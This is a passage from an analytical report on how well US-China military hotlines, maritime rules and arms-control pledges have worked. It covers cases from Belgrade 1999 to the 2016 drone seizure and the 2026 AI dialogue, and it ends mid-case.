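# How well US-China crisis-management and arms-control talks have worked, and what that implies for AI

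## The channels and agreements, and how to judge whether they work

Since the 1990s the United States and China have set up channels and agreements to keep incidents between their armed forces from turning into a war, and have made a few promises to limit weapons or stop exporting them. These include telephone lines between leaders and between defence ministries, rules for ships and aircraft that meet at close range, pledges on missile exports and commercial hacking, and most recently a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI).

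Much of the danger lies in the waters around Taiwan and in the South China Sea. China claims Taiwan, an island about 180 kilometres off its coast, and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States arms Taiwan and leaves open whether it would fight to defend it. In the South China Sea, China makes wide maritime claims that an international tribunal rejected in 2016, and American ships and aircraft operate there partly to contest them. In *Risky Competition* (2022), International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, called war between the two powers a remote prospect and saw a more immediate danger in a long political crisis after an accidental collision. The talks have covered much more than ships and aircraft, partly because both countries have nuclear weapons.

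### Crisis management, arms control and confidence-building

*Crisis management* covers the steps two governments take to keep an incident or confrontation from growing into a war. For example, if an American and a Chinese aircraft collide, the American defence secretary might telephone the Chinese defence minister to say that the collision was an accident and that the destroyer heading for the spot is looking for survivors. *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures* (Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh, 2024) lists four things, taken from the negotiation expert William Ury, that make decisions in a crisis so risky: too little time, high stakes, missing information and few usable options. A telephone line can help with the time and the information, but it doesn't lower the stakes.

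*Arms control* means agreed limits on the weapons a state may build, test, deploy or export. In a 1987 treaty, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors check that they had done so.

A *confidence-building measure* is a voluntary, usually non-binding step that makes a rival's conduct easier to understand without limiting its weapons. In 1988, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Unusually for such a measure, the agreement was binding. Each side could still test as many missiles as before, but the other side's radar operators would know what they were seeing.

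Crisis management and confidence-building overlap. A *hotline* is a communication link set up in advance so that named officials can reach each other quickly. Installing one in peacetime builds confidence, and using it after a collision is crisis management. Arms control is more clearly distinct, and that distinction matters more because people can easily mistake talks about a weapon for limits on it. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents pledged dialogue on nuclear risks. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks.

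Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, draws the same boundary for AI. Lonergan counts the dialogue and the channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 as confidence-building, because they would not slow either country's AI work or shift the balance between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the dialogue's purpose in similar terms, saying it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" in a speech reported by ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

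One argument for steps that limit nothing is that governments unwilling to accept limits may still accept these steps, and may later build on them. Another, which Witherspoon and colleagues take from the analyst Richard Darilek, is that such measures give adversaries a standing right to ask questions and expect answers, and that the habit of asking and answering may be worth more than any single answer. Ury favours such measures but also saw how they could do harm. A government can use a channel to deceive or spy, true information can make things worse if it arrives at a bad moment, and a dialogue can turn into an exchange of accusations.

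Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. *Track 1* talks are between officials only. *Track 1.5* talks mix outside experts with officials who attend in an unofficial capacity, and *Track 2* talks involve outside experts only. The less official the meeting, the more freely people can try out an idea without committing their government to it, but someone then has to take the idea to people with power. American and Chinese specialists discussed nuclear weapons informally for about 15 years in the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues, which stalled in 2019 after losing their American government funding.

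### The agreements from 1998 to 2026

Washington and Beijing reached their main military arrangements in 1998, 2008 and 2014. Several are *memoranda of understanding*, written arrangements that are politically but not legally binding. The two governments added AI to the agenda after 2023.

| Date | Channel or agreement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) | Regular meetings of the two militaries on safety at sea |
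| 1998 | Presidential hotline | Direct calls between the two leaders |
| June 1998 | Non-targeting pledge | A promise by each side not to aim nuclear missiles at the other |
| November 2000 | Chinese missile export pledge | No Chinese help for other states' nuclear-capable ballistic missiles |
| February 2008 | Defense Telephone Link | Calls between the two defence establishments |
| November 2014 | Two military memoranda of understanding | Notice of major military activities; rules of behaviour for encounters at sea, with rules for the air added in 2015 |
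| September 2015 | Cyber agreement | No state-backed theft of business secrets for commercial gain |
| 2020 | Policy Dialogue System | A framework for working-level defence talks |
| November 2023 | Official arms-control talks; summit agreement on military contacts | Discussion of nuclear policy; a return to defence talks and calls between regional commanders |
| May 2024 | AI talks in Geneva | An exchange of views on the risks of AI |
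| November 2024 | Leaders' statement on nuclear decisions | Human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and AI incident channel | Regular exchanges on AI; alerts about serious incidents |
| September 2026 | Plan for a military memorandum | Crisis communication and prevention |
| November 2026 | Plan for a "strategic stability" action plan | Steps to carry out what the two presidents had agreed |

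Each government publishes its own summary of a meeting, called a *readout*. The two readouts do not always describe an agreement in the same words, and the differences can be informative. The Chinese list of results from Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House called the same body the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The dialogue also grew out of the trade talks, where military officers have no leading part. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during a round of economic consultations that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

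Some of the latest entries are promises to reach an agreement. In September the two militaries promised to finish their memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", in Xinhua's words. They were still negotiating in mid-November. Disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the work, according to *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), a Russian news item that relays the South China Morning Post. The action plan was at an even earlier stage. The two presidents agreed on 19 November to draw one up, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

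### The Cold War model

American officials came to these talks with the Cold War in mind, and above all with two agreements that Washington had made with Moscow.

The older one grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, bargained by letters that took hours to send, translate and deliver. Near the end, Khrushchev had a reply read out on Radio Moscow to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, and it opened that August. The link was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films, and each side typed in its own language. They used text so that translators could work carefully and leaders could reread a message before answering.

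In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson used the Washington-Moscow hotline to explain that American aircraft were flying across the eastern Mediterranean to help the *Liberty*, an American ship that had been attacked. Soviet commanders might otherwise have taken the flights for the start of an American intervention.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 responded to years of harassment between American and Soviet crews. Through the 1960s, captains cut across each other's bows and pilots flew low over the other side's ships. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other's formations, banned mock attacks such as pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels, and had captains use agreed signals to show what they were about to do.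 Naval officers from both countries then met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or where it could sail.

This history was attractive as a model because the arrangements were cheap and they lasted. Witherspoon and colleagues cite the arms-control scholar John Borawski, who observed that high tension rarely weakened support in Washington and Moscow for their hotline. But they point out that the two governments did little about nuclear risk until they had come close to nuclear war over Cuba. Washington and Beijing have had no comparable crisis.

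The setting also differs. Soviet and American warships met in many seas, some close to American allies and some close to the Soviet Union, so both navies could expect to gain from rules. American and Chinese forces meet mostly near China. The first US-China maritime agreement, the MMCA, copied only part of the 1972 text. It set up the meetings, but the two sides did not agree on rules for encounters until 2014.

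### Four tests

People who disagree about whether a hotline has succeeded are often talking about different things, which four tests help to separate.

*Contact* is the test of whether one side reached the other in time. The time available depends on the event. Notice of a naval exercise can arrive days ahead and still be useful, but after a collision each side may be moving ships within hours. A working line fails this test if nobody with authority answers.

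The *information* test is whether either side learned something that changed its estimate of the other. Two ministers who read prepared accusations to each other have made contact but learned nothing. What a side learns need not be reassuring, or even true, since governments can lie over a hotline. The best evidence is what officials did next, such as whether they lowered an alert or called off a deployment.

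The test for *restraint* is whether a state stopped doing, or refrained from doing, something it could do and would otherwise have done. The last condition matters most, because a government that promises to give up something it never planned to do hasn't changed its conduct.

*Durability* is whether the channel survived a quarrel. If one government cuts off talks whenever it is angry, they will be unavailable in the weeks when an accident is most dangerous. But durability is worth little by itself, since a yearly meeting may survive every quarrel because neither government expects anything from it.

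An arrangement can do well on one test and badly on another. Johnson's 1967 message reached Moscow in time and gave Soviet leaders information they needed. It is much harder to say whether the message restrained them, because they may not have wanted to send forces anyway.

### Why restraint is hard to attribute

Contact and durability can be judged from records, such as when a call went through or when a delegation cancelled its trip. Judging restraint requires comparing what a state did with what it would have done without the agreement, which no one can observe.

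The visible record of crisis management leans towards failure because avoided crises leave little trace. A collision produces cables, hearings and memoirs, while a pilot who stays 200 metres away instead of 20 leaves historians nothing to find. Participants' testimony about talks leans towards success, since few of them want to think they wasted their time. Witherspoon and colleagues met this problem when they studied the Dartmouth Conference, a series of meetings between American and Soviet citizens that began in 1960. They concede that measuring the effect of such dialogues on policy is "difficult, if not impossible", and rely partly on participants' recollections and on the seniority of the people who came. This is good evidence that serious people valued the meetings, but weaker evidence that the meetings changed what either government did.

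Timing also makes it hard to judge whether an agreement worked. Governments tend to sign agreements when relations are already improving, or when one of them is threatening sanctions. Either condition can change conduct on its own, so a change that follows the signing may be due to the better relations or the threat rather than the agreement.

Each side also hides its intentions. If China stops a practice after promising to stop it, American analysts have to ask whether Chinese leaders gave up something they still wanted, had already lost interest in it, or moved it somewhere harder to see. Chinese analysts have the same problem with American promises. Most of the documents that might settle these questions stay secret for decades.

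A drop in dangerous incidents after an agreement may be due to the agreement or to something else. In a hypothetical case, two governments sign rules for encounters in the air. In the year before, one of them flew 200 patrols near the other's coast, and its pilots reported 20 dangerous interceptions. In the year after, they reported eight. If the number of patrols also fell, to 80, then one patrol in ten met a dangerous interception in both years, and the whole drop came from flying less. If patrols held steady at 200 but leaders had told their pilots to behave ahead of an autumn summit, the count should rise again once the summit has passed and the next quarrel begins. It would also help to compare a third country that had not signed the rules. If dangerous interceptions of its patrols fell just as steeply, the rules probably had little to do with the drop.

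Real claims about the US-China record have the same problem. International Crisis Group credited the hotlines, the maritime rules and the defence dialogues with contributing to stability, and noted that there had been no major incident since 2001. The dates give that claim only modest support. The MMCA and the presidential hotline already existed in April 2001, when an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Defense Telephone Link came almost seven years after the collision and the rules of behaviour more than 13, so neither can explain the calm before it was set up. The mechanisms may well have helped, but the calm could also have come from skilled pilots, leaders who remembered 2001 and did not want a repeat, or luck.

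## What each government thinks the talks are for

American and Chinese officials have wanted different things from these talks, so they judge success differently. American officials have mostly looked for ways to keep an accident from growing into a war while the underlying disputes continue. Chinese officials have mostly wanted to discuss the disputes themselves, above all American forces near China's coast and American support for Taiwan.

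At a forum in Beijing in July 2026, Sun Yun of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, said the two presidents had agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability" but still had no shared idea of what that meant. Sun thought Beijing cared more about cooperation and Washington more about managing disputes, starting with regular contact between the two militaries (Yang 2026, *Why US and China struggle to reach a consensus over future relationship*).

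### Guardrails

American officials often call the channels "guardrails", which implies that a hotline should work whatever the state of relations and matters most when they are bad. Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow comment on Chinese writings about crises in *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*. Hsiao compares hotlines and limits on manoeuvres to circuit-breakers that interrupt a crisis before it builds.

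Washington regards its patrols near China as lawful. It thinks the danger comes from Chinese crews who fly or steer too close, and that they should behave better. On this view, safety talks should stay clear of politics. American experts told International Crisis Group that the two governments set up the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) so that officers could discuss technical questions of safety, and that larger disagreements belonged in other forums.

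American officials also tend to think that openness is stabilising in itself. This reasoning comes from the Cold War, when the economist Thomas Schelling described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each government may suspect that the other is about to strike, and so have a reason to strike first, even if neither wants war. Notice of an exercise or a missile test reduces that fear. In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, Wu (2025), a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, observes that American participants in nuclear dialogues tend to assume, wrongly in Wu's view, that this theory holds everywhere.

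American governments have not always acted on the guardrail theory. The first Trump administration abandoned a high-level diplomatic and security dialogue in 2019, according to *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (Haenle, 2021). In 2021 the new defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to General Xu Qiliang, but Beijing offered the defence minister, Wei Fenghe, whom Xu outranked. If a channel is worth having even when relations are bad, Austin should have agreed to talk to Wei. Partly because of the dispute over rank, he spoke to no Chinese counterpart until April 2022.

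### Root causes

Chinese officials begin by asking why American ships and aircraft operate near China at all. After a meeting on maritime safety in December 2021, the Chinese defence ministry said that safety was "indivisible from national security" and that the "root cause" of the problems was American military activity and exercises. A Chinese analyst told International Crisis Group, "Don't come, and then it will be safe." Earlier in 2021, according to Haenle, ministry spokesman Tan Kefei responded to American interest in a hotline by objecting that the United States had no business asking for one while it was adding to its forces in the region.

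The Chinese list of causes also includes Taiwan, surveillance flights and naval patrols. *An Opportunity to Strengthen China-U.S. Crisis Management* (Zhang, 2025) puts the three joint US-China communiqués at the top of the agenda for high-level talks. In the last of these, from 1982, the United States said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. So when Chinese officials ask the United States to honour the communiqués, part of what they are asking is that it sell fewer weapons to Taiwan.

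Beijing also puts politics ahead of technical steps on nuclear weapons. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023) opens with principles, including a call to oppose "cold-war mentality, hegemonism and power politics". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Chinese officials have said increasingly clearly that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues.

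The two sides mean different things by "crisis prevention". In official military talks, Chinese officers have resisted working on crisis management unless they can also discuss crisis prevention, by which they mean changes in American policy. American officers accept that both subjects matter but fear getting stuck in arguments about policy. This account comes from the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials that is current to August 2026. The manual draws largely on more than 15 years of crisis simulations and discussions that Michael Swaine, an American specialist on China, led with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers.

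Americans could reply that neither government will give way on Taiwan soon, so dealing with root causes first could postpone safety measures indefinitely while ships could still collide. Many Chinese experts answer that safety measures can make the root cause worse.

### Seatbelts for speeders

Beijing believes a code of conduct for military encounters would help Washington manage the risks of operations that Beijing wants it to stop, according to Hu Bo, who directs a centre for maritime strategy at Peking University. In the Center for International Security and Strategy's *China-US Maritime Crisis Management* (2023), Hu writes that Beijing sees such a code as "giving seat belts to speeders". Hu estimates that the two militaries meet more than ten times a day, at sea or in the air, in the waters around China.

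The comparison contains two arguments. The first is that safety rules could encourage the United States to fly more patrols. If rules halved the chance of a collision on each patrol, and the United States then flew twice as many, China would face as many collisions as before and twice the surveillance. The second is that a government that agrees on the proper way to intercept a surveillance aircraft has gone some way towards accepting that the aircraft is allowed to be there. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) attributes both worries to Beijing, that crisis mechanisms embolden Washington and that codes of conduct legitimise American operations.

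The incentive argument assumes that American commanders fly more when flying is safer, and Hu offers no evidence that they do. The patrols gather intelligence and contest China's maritime claims, and Washington would still want to do both if the risk were higher. The risk also falls on Chinese crews, as in the 2001 collision, when the Chinese pilot died and the American crew survived. The argument about rights is harder to dismiss, because it would hold even if the number of patrols never changed.

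Hu would accept rules for the high seas first, where neither side disputes who owns the water, and extend them to the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait once the two militaries had built up practice and trust. The drawback is that the waters where the two governments most need rules would get them last. Hu also wants direct links between fleets and between regional commands, because commanders at those levels would quickly become involved in a crisis.

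### The weaker side's case for secrecy

Chinese scholars also doubt that the Cold War agreements are a fair model. The United States and China are less evenly matched in military power than the United States and the Soviet Union were, and Hu argues, in Freeman and McFarland's summary, that this keeps China from being as open as the United States in negotiations. Hu (2022), in *Systemic obstacles and possible solutions to crisis management*, concludes that no earlier great-power rivalry is comparable, and that the two governments should stop trying to remove mistrust and concentrate on controlling the competition. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, points out in a paper for the Toda Peace Institute that the Cold War rivals had clearly defined spheres of influence, while American and Chinese forces don't even have a buffer zone. The Stimson Center also considers the Cold War model a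 poor fit, mainly because Washington and Moscow made their agreements while relations were improving.

A weaker nuclear power might want secrecy because the openness that reassures a stronger state could let a rival destroy the weaker power's missiles. Suppose a country has 20 missiles, and its rival can spare 200 warheads to attack them and needs two for each target. If the rival knows where the missiles are, it can destroy them all with 40 warheads. If the missiles could be at any of 200 sites, the rival can hit only half the sites, and about ten missiles should survive to retaliate.

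Wu adds a historical reason. Chinese leaders decided to build nuclear weapons in January 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War. In 1963, the year before China's first test, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into a treaty limiting nuclear tests. China signed a complete test ban in 1996, by which time it had carried out 45 tests and the United States had carried out 1,050. Beijing saw countries that had finished testing writing rules for one that had not. Chinese policy therefore put building a force that could retaliate ahead of reassuring rivals.

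Wu thinks this should now change. China's stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, and Wu wants Beijing to treat preventing nuclear war as an interest it shares with Washington. But Wu doubts that Chinese strategists will agree until they believe their forces could survive a first strike. Wu asks the United States to help by accepting that it is vulnerable to Chinese retaliation, and by holding back on offensive weapons and missile defences. Wu concedes that opinion in Washington is moving the other way.

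### Crises as opportunities

American officials usually treat a crisis as a danger to contain. Strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, also treat it as a contest from which a state can gain. *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 7* (2020), a PLA National Defense University textbook for senior officers, teaches that the first duty is to keep a harmful crisis from escalating. Officers should then look for opportunities in it, and may enlarge their aims if events go well. It adds that if threats fail, limited combat may be needed to prevent a bigger war. Freeman and McFarland describe a Chinese concept of "effective control", which means steering a crisis towards China's goals, by escalating if necessary.

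Zhang and another Chinese scholar, Chen Xiancai, regard the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996 as a success for this method. China fired test missiles into the sea about 56 kilometres from Taiwan's two main commercial ports. Zhang believes Washington learned from this how sensitive the Taiwan issue was. Hsiao quotes Zhang calling the approach "fighting without breaking", and Chen claiming more bluntly that escalation is "often the only way to effectively resolve a conflict". Americans remember the crisis for the two aircraft carrier groups Washington sent to the area, so it is not clear that both sides drew the lesson Zhang describes.

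In the textbook, the university tells officers to keep communication channels open except in extreme circumstances, and adds that contact matters more as the danger grows. But it also tells them to hide some of their intentions and to plan carefully what they reveal and when. It lists hotline messages, along with media interviews, among the ways to publicise the justice of China's position. *Another "Hotline" with China Isn't the Answer* (Morris and Marcrum, 2022) quotes the advice on concealment and concludes that the PLA may avoid talking for fear of giving away its plans, but it omits the advice against cutting channels. An officer who followed the whole chapter would probably answer a hotline call but reveal little.

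The Quincy Institute finds that American as well as Chinese military doctrine reflects confidence that a crisis can be controlled. Morris and Marcrum want Washington to treat crisis management as a form of deterrence and to use its channels to signal resolve. If both governments took that advice, each would call the other mainly to show resolve.

### Who may speak

A Chinese official who doesn't answer an American call may lack permission to do so. When an American official asks for a call on the Defense Telephone Link, the request goes to an office under the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA. Senior Chinese officials cannot decide on their own whether to take the call, according to International Crisis Group. They may also see calling first as accepting blame. Freeman and McFarland add that lower-level officials who dealt directly with a foreign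 government could be accused of being under foreign influence.

Chinese leaders also need time to decide how to respond. In simulations described in the Quincy Institute manual, Chinese players started with basic questions, such as who was to blame, whether the event could have been an accident and how close to China it had happened. Swaine concludes that Chinese leaders will not respond until they have agreed on the answers, the line to take and the outcome they want. Subordinates who fear punishment hold back bad news, and military and civilian agencies share information poorly. Xi Jinping's purges have also left him with fewer advisers willing to disagree. Some of this has probably improved since 2001. Insiders say that senior leaders can now watch live video from the scene and urgent intelligence can skip the usual steps.

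American officials tend to take China's silence for hostility. They also like to propose an early call between the presidents, which Swaine considers risky. If the call comes before Chinese leaders have agreed on a response, Xi may have to take a hard position that is difficult to abandon later.

Silence can also come from a misunderstanding. International Crisis Group describes a 2020 exercise in which American and Chinese experts acted out a crisis where the PLA had shot down an American aircraft. The organisers told only the Chinese team that the shootdown was an accident. The Chinese players did not mention this in their first call because they assumed the Americans already knew. The American players thought the other team was hiding something and wondered whether the PLA had fired on purpose. They learned that it was an accident only when they asked directly.

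### Disagreement within each country

Several Chinese experts want Beijing to do more with the channels than it has been willing to do. Zhang proposes that the two governments call each other on the hotlines more often and at shorter notice, both before and during a crisis. Zhou Bo has proposed sixteen measures. Zhou noted in *US and China should learn from the Cold War* that defence officials discussed "crisis" for the first time at a new working group in 2020; earlier talks had dealt with "accidents". Johnston (2016) found in *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China* that Chinese research on crisis management more or less endorsed the standard principles.

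Even so, Zhang objects to what he sees as an American habit of creating a crisis and then demanding help in managing it, as in the 2022 visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. Other Chinese scholars are more hostile to military talks. Haenle says some of them think that uncertainty about what the PLA might do helps deter the United States, so contact that reduces uncertainty would work against China. It's hard to tell which of these scholars have influence. Wuthnow, an American specialist on the PLA, doubts that civilians such as Zhang speak for its top officers.

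American experts disagree about whether to keep trying. Morris and Marcrum think another hotline would give "false hope", because PLA leaders cannot speak to foreign militaries in a crisis until party leaders have approved their words. They would rather improve coordination among American agencies. Haenle, who worked on China at the White House under two presidents, replies that only failures make the news. He says direct talks with the Chinese military helped resolve a 2009 incident in which Chinese fishing vessels harassed the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship.

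Freeman and McFarland take a position in between. They point out that Beijing has often agreed to new channels after a crisis and then left them unused in the next one. They infer that Beijing values the talks as a way to repair relations. They argue that Washington should continue the talks for that reason, but should not count on Beijing to answer in an emergency.

### What each explanation predicts

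The explanations for Beijing's reluctance overlap, but they lead to different expectations about its conduct.

| Explanation | What Beijing should do if it is right |
|---|---|
| Root causes come first | Talk when relations are good; refuse after an American affront, even if the danger is high |
| Safety rules embolden American patrols | Resist exact rules near China; accept them where Chinese forces also benefit |
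| A weaker power needs secrecy | Become more open as its forces grow |
| A crisis can bring gains | Stay silent while it feels in control; talk when it fears losing control |
| Officials must wait for leaders | Answer late, whatever the grievance, but seldom refuse outright |

When China does not take American calls in a crisis, its officials may be waiting for instructions, or its leaders may have decided not to talk. Waiting better explains 2001, when calls from the American embassy went largely unanswered for about 12 hours after the collision. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused a call from the Pentagon. The Chinese defence ministry gave a political reason, that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere", and by then Chinese officials were no longer just waiting for instructions. Yet political stability cannot be a strict condition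 for talking, because relations were also very bad in autumn 2020, when Beijing feared an American attack and welcomed calls from the Pentagon saying that none was coming. A faster procedure could help officials who need permission but would do nothing about leaders who have decided not to talk.

The idea that Beijing uses crises for gain fits both 2020 and 2023. Beijing talked in 2020, when it thought an attack might be close, and stayed silent in 2023, when it did not. Chinese experts made a similar but more benign prediction to International Crisis Group, saying that Beijing would pick up the phone in a "real crisis". But the idea that Beijing seeks gain can fit almost any conduct, since talking and silence both count as tactics. According to an analysis in Asia Times, Beijing believes it can control crises and even wars, but not nuclear escalation. If so, it should be most willing to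 talk when nuclear use becomes a real possibility. That prediction is easier to test, but no crisis with Washington has yet done so. A wish to keep its forces hidden more easily explains Beijing's reluctance to discuss nuclear risks in peacetime.

The seatbelts argument, that safety measures encourage American forces to take more risks near China, explains China's approach to rules better than its approach to phone calls. In 2014 China's navy joined a multilateral code for encounters at sea, which also protects Chinese ships as they sail farther from home. Beijing agreed to rules with Washington the same year, but they were non-binding and left key terms vague. It has since resisted giving American crews much more clarity.

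The case for secrecy explains the past decade less well. China's stockpile more than doubled between 2015 and 2025, yet Wu was still asking in 2025 why Beijing showed so little interest in reducing nuclear risks. Wu's explanation is that American weapons and missile defences keep Chinese strategists worried about a first strike. That may be true, but it could justify putting off talks for as long as the United States keeps improving its forces. The 2026 plans for a military memorandum and a strategic-stability action plan may show that Beijing has become more confident. But Beijing agreed to them while the two presidents were meeting and relations were improving, as it would be expected to do under the root-cause view. A serious quarrel would be a better test, because China should keep talking through it if it has become more confident and break off talks if it still puts politics first.

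## Hotlines and their record in crises

The United States has two emergency telephone lines to China, one to the president and one to the defence ministry. In most confrontations since 1999, American officials did not get a useful answer on either line within a day. Some of that delay came from the procedure for arranging a call, and much of the rest from decisions by Chinese leaders.

### How a call goes through

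The two foreign ministers signed the agreement on a presidential hotline when Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, visited Beijing from 29 April to 1 May 1998, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Albright said it would help the leaders talk "rapidly, directly and candidly". China's first such hotline, to the Russian president, opened a few days after her visit, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese-Russian Hotline Established* (1998). Jiang Zemin, then China's president, and Bill Clinton first used the American hotline on 25 May, two weeks after India tested nuclear weapons.

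Before the US and Chinese presidents can talk on a hotline, their staffs have to arrange the call. One side asks for it, the other side's staff find out whether their president will take it, and the two offices then settle a time and bring in interpreters. A president who does not want to talk can stall the call by having his staff put off answering the request. The equipment guarantees only that the conversation will be private and clear if it happens.

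The Defense Telephone Link took longer to arrange. American officials proposed it in the early 2000s. In June 2007 a Chinese general said the two sides would settle the matter that September, but they did not sign an agreement until February 2008. Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, made the first call that April. He spoke briefly to the Chinese defence minister, Liang Guanglie, and congratulated him on his promotion (Baker 2008, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*).

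In September 2015 the two militaries added video and agreed on a procedure for using the link in a crisis. The text is in the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015). A call should go through these steps:

1. The side that wants to talk sends a written proposal. It names the caller and the person the caller wants to reach, with their titles, and gives the reason for the call, a time and a fallback time. It also specifies voice, video or an ordinary unsecured line.
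2. In normal times it sends the proposal 48 hours ahead. In a crisis it can ask for a call without notice.
3. The other side replies in writing within 24 hours, accepting or declining.
4. If the person requested is unavailable, or the two officials cannot agree on a time, either side may offer somebody else, including somebody more junior.
5. The officials talk, preferably within 48 hours of the proposal.

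These deadlines are slow for an emergency. If two aircraft collided at noon on a Monday and the Pentagon immediately asked for a call, the Chinese side could reply at noon on Tuesday, hold the call at noon on Wednesday, and still meet every deadline. It could also decline on Tuesday and still follow the procedure, because every step is voluntary.

The caller first has to name a counterpart, which gives the two sides a chance to argue about rank. In 2021, Lloyd Austin's request to speak to General Xu Qiliang instead of the defence minister caused offence at the Chinese defence ministry, according to an unnamed Chinese military source in CCAS's *China-US*, a summary of South China Morning Post reporting. Chinese officials are also slow to accept a call because they need the leadership's approval. Letting junior officers talk could avoid both problems, but they need permission too, so they won't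 necessarily answer faster.

Once a year, at the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, US and Chinese defence officials are supposed to review every call that either side proposed, including those that never took place. Beijing suspended the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi-Biden talks help restore US-China defence dialogues*. They were still suspended six months later, when Beijing refused a call.

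### Five cases

| Case | Channel tried | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, May 1999 | Call from president to president | About a week | Jiang accepted the call on 14 May; China had suspended military contacts |
| Collision of an American EP-3 and a Chinese fighter, April 2001 | Ambassador to foreign ministry; by one account, also president to president | About 12 hours for the ambassador | China freed the American crew after 11 days |
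| Seizure of an American underwater drone, December 2016 | Ship's radio, then diplomatic and military contacts; apparently not the Defense Telephone Link | The Chinese ship acknowledged the radio messages, then ignored them | China returned the drone after five days |
| General Milley's reassurance calls, October 2020 and January 2021 | Defense Telephone Link in October; a second call between the same generals in January | No known refusal in October; eight days from China's request in January | China's top staff officer heard directly that no attack was coming |
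| Shooting down of a Chinese balloon, February 2023 | Defense Telephone Link | Refused; the two defence ministers next spoke in April 2024 | Each government protested in public; no military clash followed |

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said its planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it. Clinton apologised in public and tried to telephone Jiang, but Freeman and McFarland recount that Jiang would not take the call for several days. Meanwhile, crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing.

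In his memoirs, Clinton recalled that when he and Jiang eventually spoke, Jiang said he did not believe Clinton had ordered the attack, but thought people in the Pentagon or the CIA might have tampered with the maps to damage relations. Clinton learned from this that Jiang did not see the bombing as American policy, and which suspicion he had to answer. An earlier call might have given him that information while the crowds were still outside the embassy. But Jiang also had an angry public to consider, and a friendly conversation with Clinton on the first day could have made him look weak.

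An American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided shortly after 9 a.m. on 1 April 2001. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan with 24 people aboard. Accounts of what happened next differ. Freeman and McFarland write that the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador. Michael Green, who then worked on Asia at the White House, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that President George W. Bush "made 12 attempts" to reach Jiang and failed.

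These accounts concern different callers, so both could be true. Ambassador Prueher's wait has better support, because a Chinese assistant foreign minister received him that evening, about 12 hours after the collision. Green was recalling the attempts 22 years later and did not give dates or say which line Bush had used. The number 12 appears in both accounts and may have moved from one to the other. Green's account is good evidence that the White House was frustrated, but not firm evidence for the number of calls.

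Diplomats settled the matter without the presidents speaking to each other. Jiang left for a tour of Latin America while China still held the crew. On 11 April Prueher gave the Chinese foreign minister a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without verbal clearance. China released the crew the next day.

**The underwater drone, 2016.** On 15 December a Chinese naval vessel picked up an American research drone in the South China Sea, off the Philippines, near the American ship that had launched it. The American crew radioed to ask for it back, and the Chinese crew acknowledged the messages but ignored the request. Neither government seems to have used the Defense Telephone Link, but they reached an understanding through other contacts within two days, and China returned the drone on 20 December. Washington had little need of a hotline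 because nobody had been hurt and a few days' delay in getting the drone back hardly mattered.

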